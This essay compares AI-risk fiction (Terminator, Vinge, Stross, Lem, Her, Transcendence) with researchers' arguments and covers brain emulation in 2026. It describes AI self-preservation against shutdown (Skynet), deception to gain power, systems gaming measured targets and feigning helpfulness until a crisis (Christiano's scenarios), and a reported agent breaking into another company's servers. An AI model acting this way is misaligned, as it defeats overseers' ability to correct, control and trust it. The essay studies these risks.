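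Later films, which Cameron did not direct, make the disaster harder to prevent. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the attack on Cyberdyne has only delayed Skynet, because the military has continued the work. Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a virus, and the military gives it control of the defence network to remove the virus. This is the clearest case in the series of Skynet gaining power by deception. The heroes look for its central computer and find that it has none. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that will link everyone's devices. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have erased Skynet from history, but a different system called Legion, built for cyberwarfare, has taken its place.

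Yglesias considers the 2003 film realistic in this respect. Sarah Connor can blow up one laboratory, but the United States will keep developing military AI as long as it fears that Russia or China will do so. He concludes that somebody has to work out how to build such a system safely. He does not consider the alternative of a treaty between the rivals.

### Comparing the films with the researchers' argument

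| | First two films | Researchers' argument | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the goal | Skynet starts out defending a country; no character explains what it wants afterwards | Makers specify a goal badly, or training produces one that nobody chose | Unclear |
| Motive | People threaten its existence | Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on | Largely |
| Speed of takeoff | 25 days from activation to war | Days or months if takeoff is fast, years or decades if it is slow | Yes, with a fast takeoff |
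| Route to power | The military gives it the missiles | The machine deceives, hacks or persuades its way to power, or people hand it over | Partly |
| Means of killing | Nuclear war, then camps and armed robots | Whatever works best, possibly as a side effect of something else | No |
| Chance of human victory | People win after three decades | Very small against a superintelligence | No |

The largest gap in the story is the origin of Skynet's goal. Yglesias assumes that the military told Skynet to eliminate threats and that it applied the instruction too widely, which would make it similar to Williamson's humanoids. Reese's remark about "the other side" fits this assumption, but no character mentions such an instruction.

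Many researchers now worry less about a bad instruction than about drives that nobody intended. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed this possibility in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), which covers "alien drives" that emerge in training and systems that people grow more than they craft. The closest parallel in the films is Dyson's chip, which gives Cyberdyne a working technology before anyone there understands it.

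Growing "at a geometric rate" means multiplying by the same factor in each equal period, but the phrase doesn't specify the factor. If Skynet's ability doubled every day, it would be about 34 million times as great after 25 days, but if it grew by 1% a day, it would be only 28% greater. Neither case is a runaway of the kind Good described. Both correspond to an *r* of exactly 1 in the earlier numerical example, where every improvement takes equally long.

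Skynet also learns, but as far as anyone mentions, it doesn't redesign itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest in 2026, warned of something closer to Good's loop. According to Adevărul's *De ce se tem experții AI de dispariția omenirii*, he said AI systems might start improving their own source code, which could shorten development cycles from months to minutes.

Starting a nuclear war is an odd choice for a machine that wants to survive, as Skynet does, because the war destroys the power stations, factories and communications a computer needs. Čapek's robots made a similar mistake. A more capable machine would presumably cooperate until it could run an economy by itself, and only then turn on people, if it still had a reason to. In the second film, however, Skynet cannot wait, because its operators are about to switch it off.

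### Malice or self-preservation?

For years, people who worried about AI risk asked others not to compare it with *The Terminator*. When Yglesias raised the comparison on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covered AI risk for Vox, replied that AI risk did not look much like the film. She ridiculed stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris called armies of malicious robots "the Terminator scenario" and contrasted it with the real concern, alignment. Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible on his side thought that computers would start wanting to hurt people without a cause.

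In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, the computer scientist Eden (2016) called Skynet malevolent and argued that the idea of hostile machines appearing spontaneously was anthropomorphic and very unlikely to come true. In his view the danger is indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to. The wider the gap in intelligence, the less a superintelligence might care what happened to humans. Eden thought *2001* and *Ex Machina* portrayed AI more rationally.

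In 2022, an essayist who writes as skluug pointed to dialogue in both films showing that Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, which makes the plot an example of instrumental convergence. The essay reduces the case for concern to two claims, both true of Skynet: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and this AI may not share their goals. Yglesias took up the argument and added that Skynet cannot achieve its goals if it is destroyed.

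Some newspapers now describe Skynet in the same way. When an OpenAI agent broke into another company's servers in July 2026, Kellman and Bahr wrote in *James Cameron tried to warn us* (2026) that Skynet acts in "a bid for self-preservation". *AI* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, also said that Skynet does not hate people. It compared the film with the views of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

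Almost nothing in the dialogue of the first two films suggests that Skynet is malicious. Reese tells Sarah that a Terminator "doesn't feel pity, or remorse, or fear", and a machine without feelings has no hatred either. Critics who see malice may be thinking of images such as the tank rolling over a field of human skulls, or of other stories. skluug suggests *The Matrix*, in which an AI calls humanity a plague. The sequels may have contributed too. In *Genisys*, Skynet has a human form and scolds mankind for paying lip service to peace.

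The case for instrumental convergence is better but incomplete. Bostrom's machine wants to survive to make paper clips, and HAL to complete its mission, but nobody in the *Terminator* films says what Skynet wants to survive for. Its goal can hardly be to defend the United States, since it provokes an attack that destroys the country, unless it only wants to win on points, like Wiener's war-gaming computer. Otherwise, it may simply value its existence, as animals do. A survival instinct that appears as soon as a machine becomes self-aware would be an example of the anthropomorphism that Eden objected to.

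The viewer therefore has to imagine a goal for Skynet, but this takes less invention than imagining that it hates people. Eden cited Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments that a machine might develop self-preservation without anyone programming it in. He could have classified Skynet as dangerous because it is indifferent to people.

A scene in the longer version of the second film suits the researchers' argument even better. The reprogrammed Terminator explains that its processor can learn, but that Skynet turns this ability off before sending a Terminator out alone. Skynet evidently has the same problem its makers had. It needs capable machines but does not trust them to keep serving its purposes if they learn too much.

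### What remains misleading

Even if Skynet has the right motive, the comparison can give people wrong ideas about the danger, including the idea that it depends on consciousness. In the second film, Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular minute, and disaster follows at once. The Terminator's account makes this sound like an awakening, though "self-aware" could mean only that Skynet knows that it exists and that people can switch it off, which any good planner in its position would need to know. In the researchers' argument, a machine needs only a goal and the ability to plan to be dangerous, and it could have both without any inner experience. Anyone who learned about AI from the film might consider a system safe until it woke up.

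The war against the robots is a bigger problem. People armed with rifles and explosives defeat machines that never do anything especially clever, and Skynet has its best idea, using Russia to kill its enemies at home, on the first day. skluug accepts this objection, explaining that there would be no film if people stood no chance, and concludes that on this point real AI risk would be "worse than Terminator". Some readers of the essay also objected that the films locate the danger in androids, so a viewer might conclude that software without a body is harmless, or that a ban on armed robots would be enough.

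Sceptics have made a similar mistake. In a BBC article, experts reassured readers that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. Yglesias calls this a red herring, because a computer can launch a missile, and Skynet does most of its killing with missiles. The BBC also reassured readers that AI systems could do only narrow tasks, such as playing Go or recognising faces. That was a fair point then, but today's systems can do many kinds of work.

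Time travel is easier to set aside, since people who ask whether AI is like *The Terminator* aren't asking about time machines. But it lets the films avoid explaining how anyone invented the technology behind Skynet, because Dyson gets it from a machine that Skynet sent. Time travel also gives the characters a precise warning, with a date and the name of the engineer responsible.

The hardest objection to assess is about how audiences will react to the comparison. skluug suspected that most people who reject it do so because they think the film is silly and don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug called this "fundamentally dishonest" and short-sighted, since people who are told that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then hear about machines exterminating humanity, will wonder whether they have misunderstood. Critics replied that engineers and officials have to decide quickly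 whether an idea deserves their time, and that some will assume the speaker got it from a film. skluug later conceded that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, and that the comparison might attract some audiences and put off others.

Piper suggested the cigarette company Philip Morris as a better comparison, but few listeners would associate it with extinction. Yglesias argued that because the films annoy complacent AI researchers, worried researchers should use them. This does not follow, since an argument can annoy opponents without persuading anyone else. Both sides relied on their own impressions of how experts react. One person who often explained AI risk to others reported that the film made the subject more vivid to listeners without making it less plausible, and that most easily ignored the time travel.

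### Losing control without a war

Skynet takes power in a single night. Some researchers think people are more likely to lose control of AI gradually. "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how this could happen.

In his first scenario, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, and a company can measure its profits more easily than whether it does any good. A system trained to reduce reported crime might do so partly by preventing crime and partly by discouraging people from reporting it. Regulators notice and correct some of these failures, but they too rely on measurements, which the systems learn to satisfy. By most measures, life continues to improve. Human judgement has less and less influence on where society is going, until people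 can no longer change its direction. Nobody attacks anyone, and there is no date like 29 August 1997 on which people lose control. The scenario is much closer to the slow growth of dependence in Butler's *Erewhon* than to Skynet.

Christiano's second scenario ends more violently. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence. Since being helpful is a good way to gain influence, such systems would do well in tests, and people would give them more and more responsibility. They would keep cooperating until a crisis, such as a war or a large cyberattack, allowed many of them to stop at once. By then people would depend on them too heavily to recover.

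Dylan Matthews used both scenarios in a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He took "influence" to mean the power to persuade people. According to skluug, Christiano replied that he had meant influence of every kind, with control of the military as a central example, and that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". That scenario does end similarly, but the first two films lack the long period beforehand when the machines behave well and when people would have to detect or correct the problem.

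### Cameron on real AI

Cameron has warned about AI for years, usually about weapons and seldom about a machine that fears for its life. In a 2017 interview about a new *Terminator* film, published by the film's producer, Skydance, he said that what had been science fiction in the 1980s was "imminent". His best-known remark, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen", began as a joke. BGR's *Avatar Director James Cameron's Prediction About AI Is Terrifying* dates it to July 2023, when he also predicted an arms race that would lead to battles too fast for people to stop.

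He made a similar argument to *Rolling Stone* in August 2025. According to GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, he saw a danger of "a Terminator-style apocalypse" if countries combined AI with nuclear weapons. In his view, only a superintelligence could make decisions fast enough. He hoped that people would keep a human involved, but pointed out that human mistakes had already brought the world close to nuclear war. The other two threats he named were nuclear weapons and the destruction of the natural world, and he added, "Maybe the superintelligence is the answer."

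Such a war could begin even if every machine did what its makers wanted, because the danger comes from the speed and the weapons. Cameron's concern is therefore closer to how Skynet gains power than to its motive. He was careful not to call his last remark a prediction. It resembles the reasoning of Forbin's government in *Colossus*, which trusted a computer with its missiles because people make mistakes.

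He does not oppose AI in general. He sits on the board of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and The A.V. Club reports that he has been learning to use such tools for his own films. But he objects to generating a performance without an actor, which he called "horrifying" in CBS News' *Avatar* interview.

He has also found it hard to write another *Terminator* film. In August 2025 he told CNN that he didn't know what to write that real events wouldn't overtake, according to The Express Tribune's *Yesterday's fantasy, today's reality*. A few months later he had a stack of notes about three inches thick. In Gizmodo's *James Cameron Wants a New 'Terminator,' But Reality Is Making It Difficult*, he said he planned to set the story a couple of years ahead because nobody knows what will happen even a year or two from now.

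The new film may have little in common with the old ones. TechNode's *卡梅隆全身心回归《终结者 7》* (2026) reports that James Cameron wants to discard everything specific to the series' past 40 years and write about powerless people who get no help from those in charge. In RadarOnline's *Hasta La Vista, Baby! Radar Reveals the Secrets Behind 'Terminator 2'* (2026), he called for "a broader interpretation" of the time war and of superintelligence, in a film without Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the Terminator.

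Cameron told an audience in Dubai that the original film came from a dream about a chrome skeleton emerging from a fire, according to Gulf News' *James Cameron at Megacampus Dubai*. Its origin in a dream rather than a theory about AI may help explain why the robot gets most of the screen time and Skynet only a few lines.

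## How can a writer portray a mind smarter than any human?

In the first two *Terminator* films, Cameron never had to show how Skynet thinks. But a writer who puts a superintelligence at the centre of a story has to work out what it would say and do using only a human mind.

Vernor Vinge ran into this problem in the 1960s. In his story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), scientists make a chimpanzee named Norman about as intelligent as a person and link him to a huge database. Vinge thought the important story would be a sequel about the first human to receive such a link. He never wrote it, but he sent something similar to John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had written *The Last Evolution*. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had only tried to extrapolate a technology,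 and felt he had fallen into an abyss.

By 1993, Vinge thought the whole genre had the same problem. Writers who tried to base their stories on real technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he explained how this differs from ordinary surprise at new inventions. Mark Twain, brought forward to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish.

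A novelist can portray a mind that merely thinks faster than people, which Vinge called "weakly superhuman", by taking a month to devise a plan that the character thinks of in a second, or by starting from the solution and working backwards, as detective writers do. Extra time doesn't help a novelist portray what Vinge called strong superhumanity. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

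### What can the weaker player predict?

Chess shows more exactly what people can know about a stronger mind. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The weaker player can therefore forecast the result of a long match but cannot name the winning moves, because anyone who could name them could also play them and would no longer be the weaker player.

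An example on LessWrong uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and that an onlooker with no idea which is best gives each a 5% chance. If a player that picks one of the 20 at random replaces Deep Blue, her forecast of the next move stays the same, but her forecast of the result changes completely, because she knows that Deep Blue chooses moves for consequences she cannot calculate. She should suspect that a strange move by Deep Blue has an advantage she missed, but that the same move by the random player is a blunder.

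A novelist, like someone watching a grandmaster play a weaker opponent, can say who will win and how the loser will feel without knowing why the moves work. But everyone knows what a chess player wants, whereas a superintelligence might have aims that nobody has guessed. LessWrong replies that people could still recognise some of its intermediate steps. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could tell that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. This is instrumental convergence from an observer's point of view. It lets the observer predict that a superintelligence will gather energy, but it doesn't tell a novelist what to put in the next chapter. Even the prediction of victory can be wrong, since a grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may well lose to a good amateur.

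Yudkowsky turned the chess argument into fiction in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr Humman, who plays at a small-town club, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, as if their ratings were only 70 points apart. He loses, but believes he could have won until he lost his last rook. During the game, the master is also playing two other people and editing an essay, and he holds back so that Humman might learn something. Humman then suggests that they form a team to cover each other's weaknesses. Yudkowsky could write both characters because real masters can explain how they think. Nobody can interview a superintelligence, but a story can still show one from the viewpoint of a person who has not noticed that he is losing.

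### Missing the event

The oldest way around Campbell's objection is to have the genius die before doing much. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* (2025), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang traces this solution to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence. An early death works less well for the singularity, because one character's death cannot undo a change in a whole civilisation. Writers had to find other ways to keep the new minds out of sight, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* lists several. Vinge (2005) estimated in a talk that about half of modern interstellar adventures, including almost all of his own, had posthuman or transhuman players in the background.

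The characters in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) miss the singularity. Their devices create "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops. People who were inside bobbles during the twenty-third century come out to find the Earth empty. Fifty million years later, a few hundred of them have gathered to start a new civilisation, and someone murders one of the leaders by leaving her outside when the others jump ahead in time. She lives alone for decades before she dies, and a detective from the twenty-first century investigates.

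The people who entered their bobbles last have the best technology, so the reader can see that progress was speeding up when the evidence stops. The detective solves the murder, but nobody can prove what happened to everyone else. Some survivors believe aliens killed humanity, others believe it destroyed itself, and one of the last to leave suspects that it turned into something greater. Vinge favours the last explanation, but the empty planet is equally consistent with extinction.

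Maisonneuve (2010) compared the singularity to Edmund Burke's idea of the sublime, which produces terror and awe at once. *Marooned in Realtime* leans towards awe, mixed with grief at having been left out, and has little terror because whatever happened is over.

### Limits set by physics

For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge invented a galaxy in which the laws of nature limit intelligence by region. Near the centre, in the Unthinking Depths, even human-level thought is impossible. Earth lies in the next region, the Slow Zone, where nothing can travel faster than light and no mind can greatly exceed a human one. The Beyond lies farther out and has faster ships and cleverer machines. The outermost region, the Transcend, is home to superintelligences called Powers. Vinge told the magazine *Lightspeed* that he devised the zones to get around the limits the singularity imposes on writers,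 and he called the assumption behind them magical.

The plot begins when human researchers at the edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and wake a hostile Power, the Blight. It hides its growth from them, and it experiences each hour as longer than all the time before. The researchers understand too late, and only one ship gets away. The Blight spreads through the Beyond, turning people into puppets, and kills another Power that opposes it. A device from the same archive finally defeats the Blight by pushing the Slow Zone outwards until it swallows the Blight and many innocent civilisations.

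This is the most frightening of Vinge's solutions, because the superintelligence, the Blight, is active throughout the book. He shows what it does to its victims but almost nothing of how it thinks. No human outwits it. The heroes race to reach the escaped ship carrying the device, and when they activate it, the laws of nature change in a way that stops the Blight. Without the zones, the Blight would have had no reason to stop anywhere. The nearest real equivalent of the Slow Zone would be a worldwide limit on computing power, which people would have to negotiate and enforce.

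### The family left behind

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) takes its characters through the singularity instead of avoiding it. The book, which grew out of a series of magazine stories, follows three generations of a family that Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* calls dysfunctional. Manfred Macx gives away business ideas in the early twenty-first century. His daughter Amber copies her mind into a computer and travels to another star in a ship the size of a soda can. Her son Sirhan lives in a floating habitat above Saturn while the inner planets disappear.

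The planets disappear because the descendants of automated companies are taking them apart to build computers. On her travels, according to HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)*, Amber has already found a star surrounded by microscopic AIs that convert all the spare matter into copies of themselves. No human can take part in the new minds' economy at home and remain recognisably human. The new minds have no quarrel with the Macx family and mostly ignore it, but the family has to flee anyway, like the animals in the road builder's forest. Of these works, *Accelerando* shows most clearly how indifference can be dangerous.

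Readers can follow all this because the family never outgrows its divorces, debts and grudges. Stross hides what the new minds do with a solar system's worth of computing power, but he brings one superior mind much closer. The family's robot cat, Aineko, turns out to have been manipulating its owners for generations. Readers have watched it do this without recognising the moves, much as Mr Humman watched his opponent. Vinge called the novel probably the most courageous walkthrough into the singularity, but added that, by Stross's own account, the chapters set in the 2070s were no longer a serious claim about what such a world would be like.

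### A lecture, then silence

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem took a bolder approach in *Golem XIV* (published in part in 1973 and in full in 1981) by letting the machine speak for itself. The American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy, but the fourteenth Golem announces that it has no interest in strategy or American supremacy. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists. The book consists of two lectures, with introductions and an afterword by fictional humans.

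In the first lecture, Golem argues that living things exist to carry the genetic code, and that evolution's work has been getting worse. It considers the algae that evolved to live on sunlight a greater achievement than any eagle or human. In the second lecture, which is about itself, Golem says that intelligence cannot grow smoothly without limit, because its levels are separated by zones of silence, in which a mind loses contact with those below. Then Golem stops talking, and the scholar who writes the afterword can only report guesses about whether it reached the next level or died trying.

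The lectures are as intelligent as Lem could make them, and they contain real arguments that a reader can dispute. To explain their limits, Lem has Golem simplify its thoughts for the audience and adopt a personality it does not have. Golem then falls silent just when Lem would have had to write something more intelligent. The machine neither hates people nor needs their company, and the book inspires awe at how small a place humanity occupies in its thoughts. Lem presents Golem's opinions at length but reveals very little about what it might do to the world to become more intelligent.

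### Departure

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with his computer's operating system, which chooses the name Samantha after reading a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second. She later tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. When all the operating systems leave, Samantha explains that she feels as if she is reading a book she loves, but so slowly that the spaces between the words have become almost infinite.

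Until then, Jonze portrays her superiority mainly through speed and numbers, which makes her weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense. When her thoughts go beyond that, the audience no longer hears them. She introduces Theodore to an artificial version of the philosopher Alan Watts, then asks to continue her conversation with Watts without words.

The film also never fully explains how the machines can leave so peacefully. Samantha mentions that they have written an upgrade that lets them run without matter. This line lets Jonze avoid the conflict that instrumental convergence predicts, since a mind that needs no metal, electricity or land has no reason to take them from people. The audience never learns whether the company that sold the operating systems tried to stop them. Theodore is heartbroken but safe, and viewers are likely to feel awe and some sadness. As a forecast, the ending assumes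 that a superior mind would lose interest in people before it had any use for what they own.

### Is the wall a fact about the future?

The Australian writer and critic Damien Broderick took Vinge's wall seriously. *Terrible Angels* (Broderick, 2012) begins with the future that failed to arrive. The last Space Shuttle has gone to a museum, and the world's economies are close to disaster. Broderick suggests this may be only a brief dip in a rising curve. He pictures technical progress as a series of S-shaped curves, each taking over as the one before flattens out, so the limits of any single technology would not stop progress overall. Writers would then be unable to see what lay ahead, and science fiction would lose one of its traditional uses, because there would be "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance".

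Broderick may well be right that nobody could describe the particular accident, but a warning does not always need that much detail. The weaker chess player cannot say which piece will fall first and still has good reason not to bet on winning. Rapid progress makes forecasts go out of date sooner, but to argue that the future is unknowable, Vinge needs his further claim about minds that people cannot understand. Even that claim casts more doubt on predictions of what those minds would do than on predictions of the outcome.

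Other writers have treated the wall as a challenge. In *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl* (2013), the critic Joshua Raulerson describes a generation that accepted the singularity as a premise but rejected Vinge's view that "you have to be there" to write about it intelligently. Stross compared the idea to a turd Vinge left in the punchbowl of science fiction, which writers could either ignore or use as fertiliser. Raulerson concedes that earnest fiction that makes definite predictions about real events may be finished.

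James Wallace Harris goes further and calls Campbell's objection silly. In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), he points out that Campbell's magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945. He adds that a dog may not understand reading, but it understands a good deal about people and may even notice things they miss. He thinks writers need only imagine slight improvements on existing human abilities, as Daniel Keyes did in *Flowers for Algernon*, where an operation turns a man with a low IQ into a genius.

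The comparison with rockets is weak, because a writer doesn't have to think like a rocket to describe one. The advice about slight improvements is sensible, but it doesn't cover the difficult case, since Keyes's hero never exceeds the highest human abilities. Harris's dog is a better argument, because it suggests that an observer can learn a superior being's habits, and what to expect from it, without thinking as it does. A dog also knows nothing of mortgages or vaccines, though some of the human decisions that matter most to its life depend on them.

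Bolder imagination would not necessarily make writers better at predicting the future either. Broderick recalls that the engineer G. Harry Stine complained in 1961 and again in 1985 that science fiction was too conservative. When Broderick asked him about it in 1996, Stine replied that it still was, but did not address how wildly optimistic his own projections had been.

Chiang had already tested Campbell's rule in "Understand" (1991), a story told by a man whose intelligence grows far beyond human limits after a hormone treatment. The narrator says he has invented a new language because existing ones are too clumsy for his thoughts, but he has to say so in English. He meets a second patient, equally intelligent, who wants to save the world, while the narrator cares only about understanding. They fight, and the rival kills him by speaking a single word, having secretly primed him to react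 to it. A reader can follow the quarrel and the plan but could never have devised the word. The narrator remains intelligible largely because he started out as an ordinary man and can look back on that life. *Transcendence* (2014) has the same advantage, since its machine begins as a copy of a scientist's mind.

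## What does Transcendence say about superintelligence, and why did scientists respond to it?

The superintelligence in Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014) starts as a copy of a dying man's mind, made by *uploading*, or whole brain emulation, which reproduces the workings of a human brain in a computer. Early in the film, the AI researcher Will Caster, played by Johnny Depp, tells an audience that a conscious machine would soon surpass the combined intelligence of everyone who has ever lived. In IMDb's version of the speech, he goes on, "Some scientists refer to this as 'the Singularity.' I call it 'Transcendence.'"

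### From upload to blackout

After the speech, a member of an extremist group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) shoots Will with a bullet laced with radioactive polonium, which leaves him about a month to live. His wife Evelyn and their friend Max Waters, who are also scientists, copy his mind into the quantum computer they have been working on. Will dies, and the copy asks Evelyn to connect it to the internet. Max doubts that the copy is really Will and wants to shut it down, so Evelyn sends him away. RIFT kidnaps him and tracks her down, and she connects the copy just before the group destroys the equipment.

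The upload makes a fortune on the financial markets, which Evelyn spends on an underground laboratory in Brightwood, a remote desert town. Over two years there, the upload makes discoveries in energy, medicine and nanotechnology. Its microscopic machines cure a blind man and give another the strength to lift 800 pounds. They also link the patients to the upload, which can take control of them. This frightens Evelyn. Wind and water carry the machines out into the world, where they begin to remove pollution and disease.

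By now the upload has spread to networked computers everywhere. The FBI joins RIFT, and Max helps to write a virus that will destroy the upload and the world's networks with it. Evelyn infects herself, expecting the upload to take in the virus when it copies her mind. The upload, now in a new body that looks like Will's, recognises the virus at once. Then soldiers shell the laboratory, fatally wounding Evelyn, and RIFT's leader threatens to kill Max. The upload has only enough power left to either heal Evelyn or accept the virus. At her request, it accepts the virus to save Max. The couple die together, and the virus causes a worldwide blackout. Three years later, in the couple's old garden, which a metal mesh has shielded, Max sees a drop of water clean a puddle of oil, a sign that some of the particles have survived.

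### How plausible is the rise to power?

In 2014 people who studied superintelligence took uploading seriously, though most AI researchers did not. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, discusses it at length. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to the book, describes uploading as one of two possible routes, along with writing intelligent programs directly. In a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, 46% of respondents from conferences on human-level AI chose brain emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, but none of the highly cited AI researchers who replied did. Bostrom also thought AI was the more likely route.

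An upload would still have large advantages over a living scientist. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, mentions that people can copy and edit a digital mind and give it more memory. An upload that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would do almost three years' thinking in a day. Speed alone would make it only "weakly superhuman" in Vinge's sense, and the film never explains how a fast copy of Will becomes a better kind of mind.

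The rise takes about two years, which puts it at the quick end of a slow takeoff. In *Film Review*, Seth Baum (2014), who researches global catastrophes, called the takeoff "fairly soft" and noted that many commentators expect real AI to be more powerful than this upload. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought people should prepare for a faster one. The film's characters gain little from the extra time. By the time the government acts, it cannot remove the upload without also destroying the networks everyone depends on.

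The upload acquires money, electricity, computing power and influence over people, roughly the resources that instrumental convergence predicts it would seek. Each also has an innocent use. The money pays for a laboratory that cures the sick, so an observer cannot infer the upload's final goal from what it buys.

The technology in Transcendence drew criticism. The New Atlantis objected that quantum computing had nothing to do with AI, and the AI expert Barney Pell said the film's self-organising particles might well violate the laws of physics. Stuart Russell called some of the technical details "a non-starter" but considered the basic premise of superhuman AI quite possible.

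### Would the copy share Will's values?

Max warns Evelyn that if they miss anything, even a childhood memory, they won't know what they are dealing with. His worry matches a distinction researchers make between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal processes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would remember the event or report that it could not.

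In the film, Evelyn and Max make the copy by recording Will's brain activity through electrodes while he reads words aloud. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, such recordings are often not enough to show how a brain works, because many different models would fit them. Researchers also need a map of the connections between the cells, which they can currently get only by slicing up a dead brain. The copy could therefore be partly a simulation that fills the gaps with plausible guesses, including about what Will valued. Evelyn recognises his voice and jokes, but a simulation would get those right too.

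Even a perfect copy of Will might not be trustworthy. It would have his faults as well as his virtues, and Will never had to resist the temptations of controlling every computer on Earth. The copy would also have to change to become superintelligent. Since nobody knows how the brain produces intelligence or values, anyone who altered the copy to make it more intelligent might damage its values without noticing.

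Some researchers have nevertheless hoped that uploads would be safer than other AI because they would at least begin with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. It might be unstable partly because fast uploads could also do AI research quickly, so they might not remain the most capable minds for long. In the month *Transcendence* opened, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that publishing emulation technology openly makes it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if computers are bound to be insecure. In the film, the upload breaks into the world's computers, and a virus later infects the upload.

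### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has yet uploaded even a fly's brain. In September 2026, two Google scientists announced the largest complete brain map so far in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system and the 125 million connections between them. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain wrote that modelling it "remains out of reach".

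The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail measures about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and as of 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

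Recording a living brain is harder still, because the brain has to survive the procedure, whereas scientists can take their time imaging a dead one. No one has recorded every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal, including the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore hope to learn from small animals how to infer a brain's activity from its wiring. They believe that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

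In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video in which a virtual insect walks towards food, stops to clean itself and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in a model of about 140,000 brain cells, and the model calculates the brain's response. A few of its output neurons then steer the body, whose movement changes what the fly senses. The company acknowledged that the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones, that its vision is "somewhat decorative", and that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking movements.

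Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained it to walk. A convincing walk is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is controlling the body. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga said a random network might have done as well as Eon's. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

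After the September map came out, people on social media made virtual flies play the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could trace made little real use of the fly's wiring. He explained that a map gives the number of connections between two cells but not their exact strength or delay, or the cells' electrical properties.

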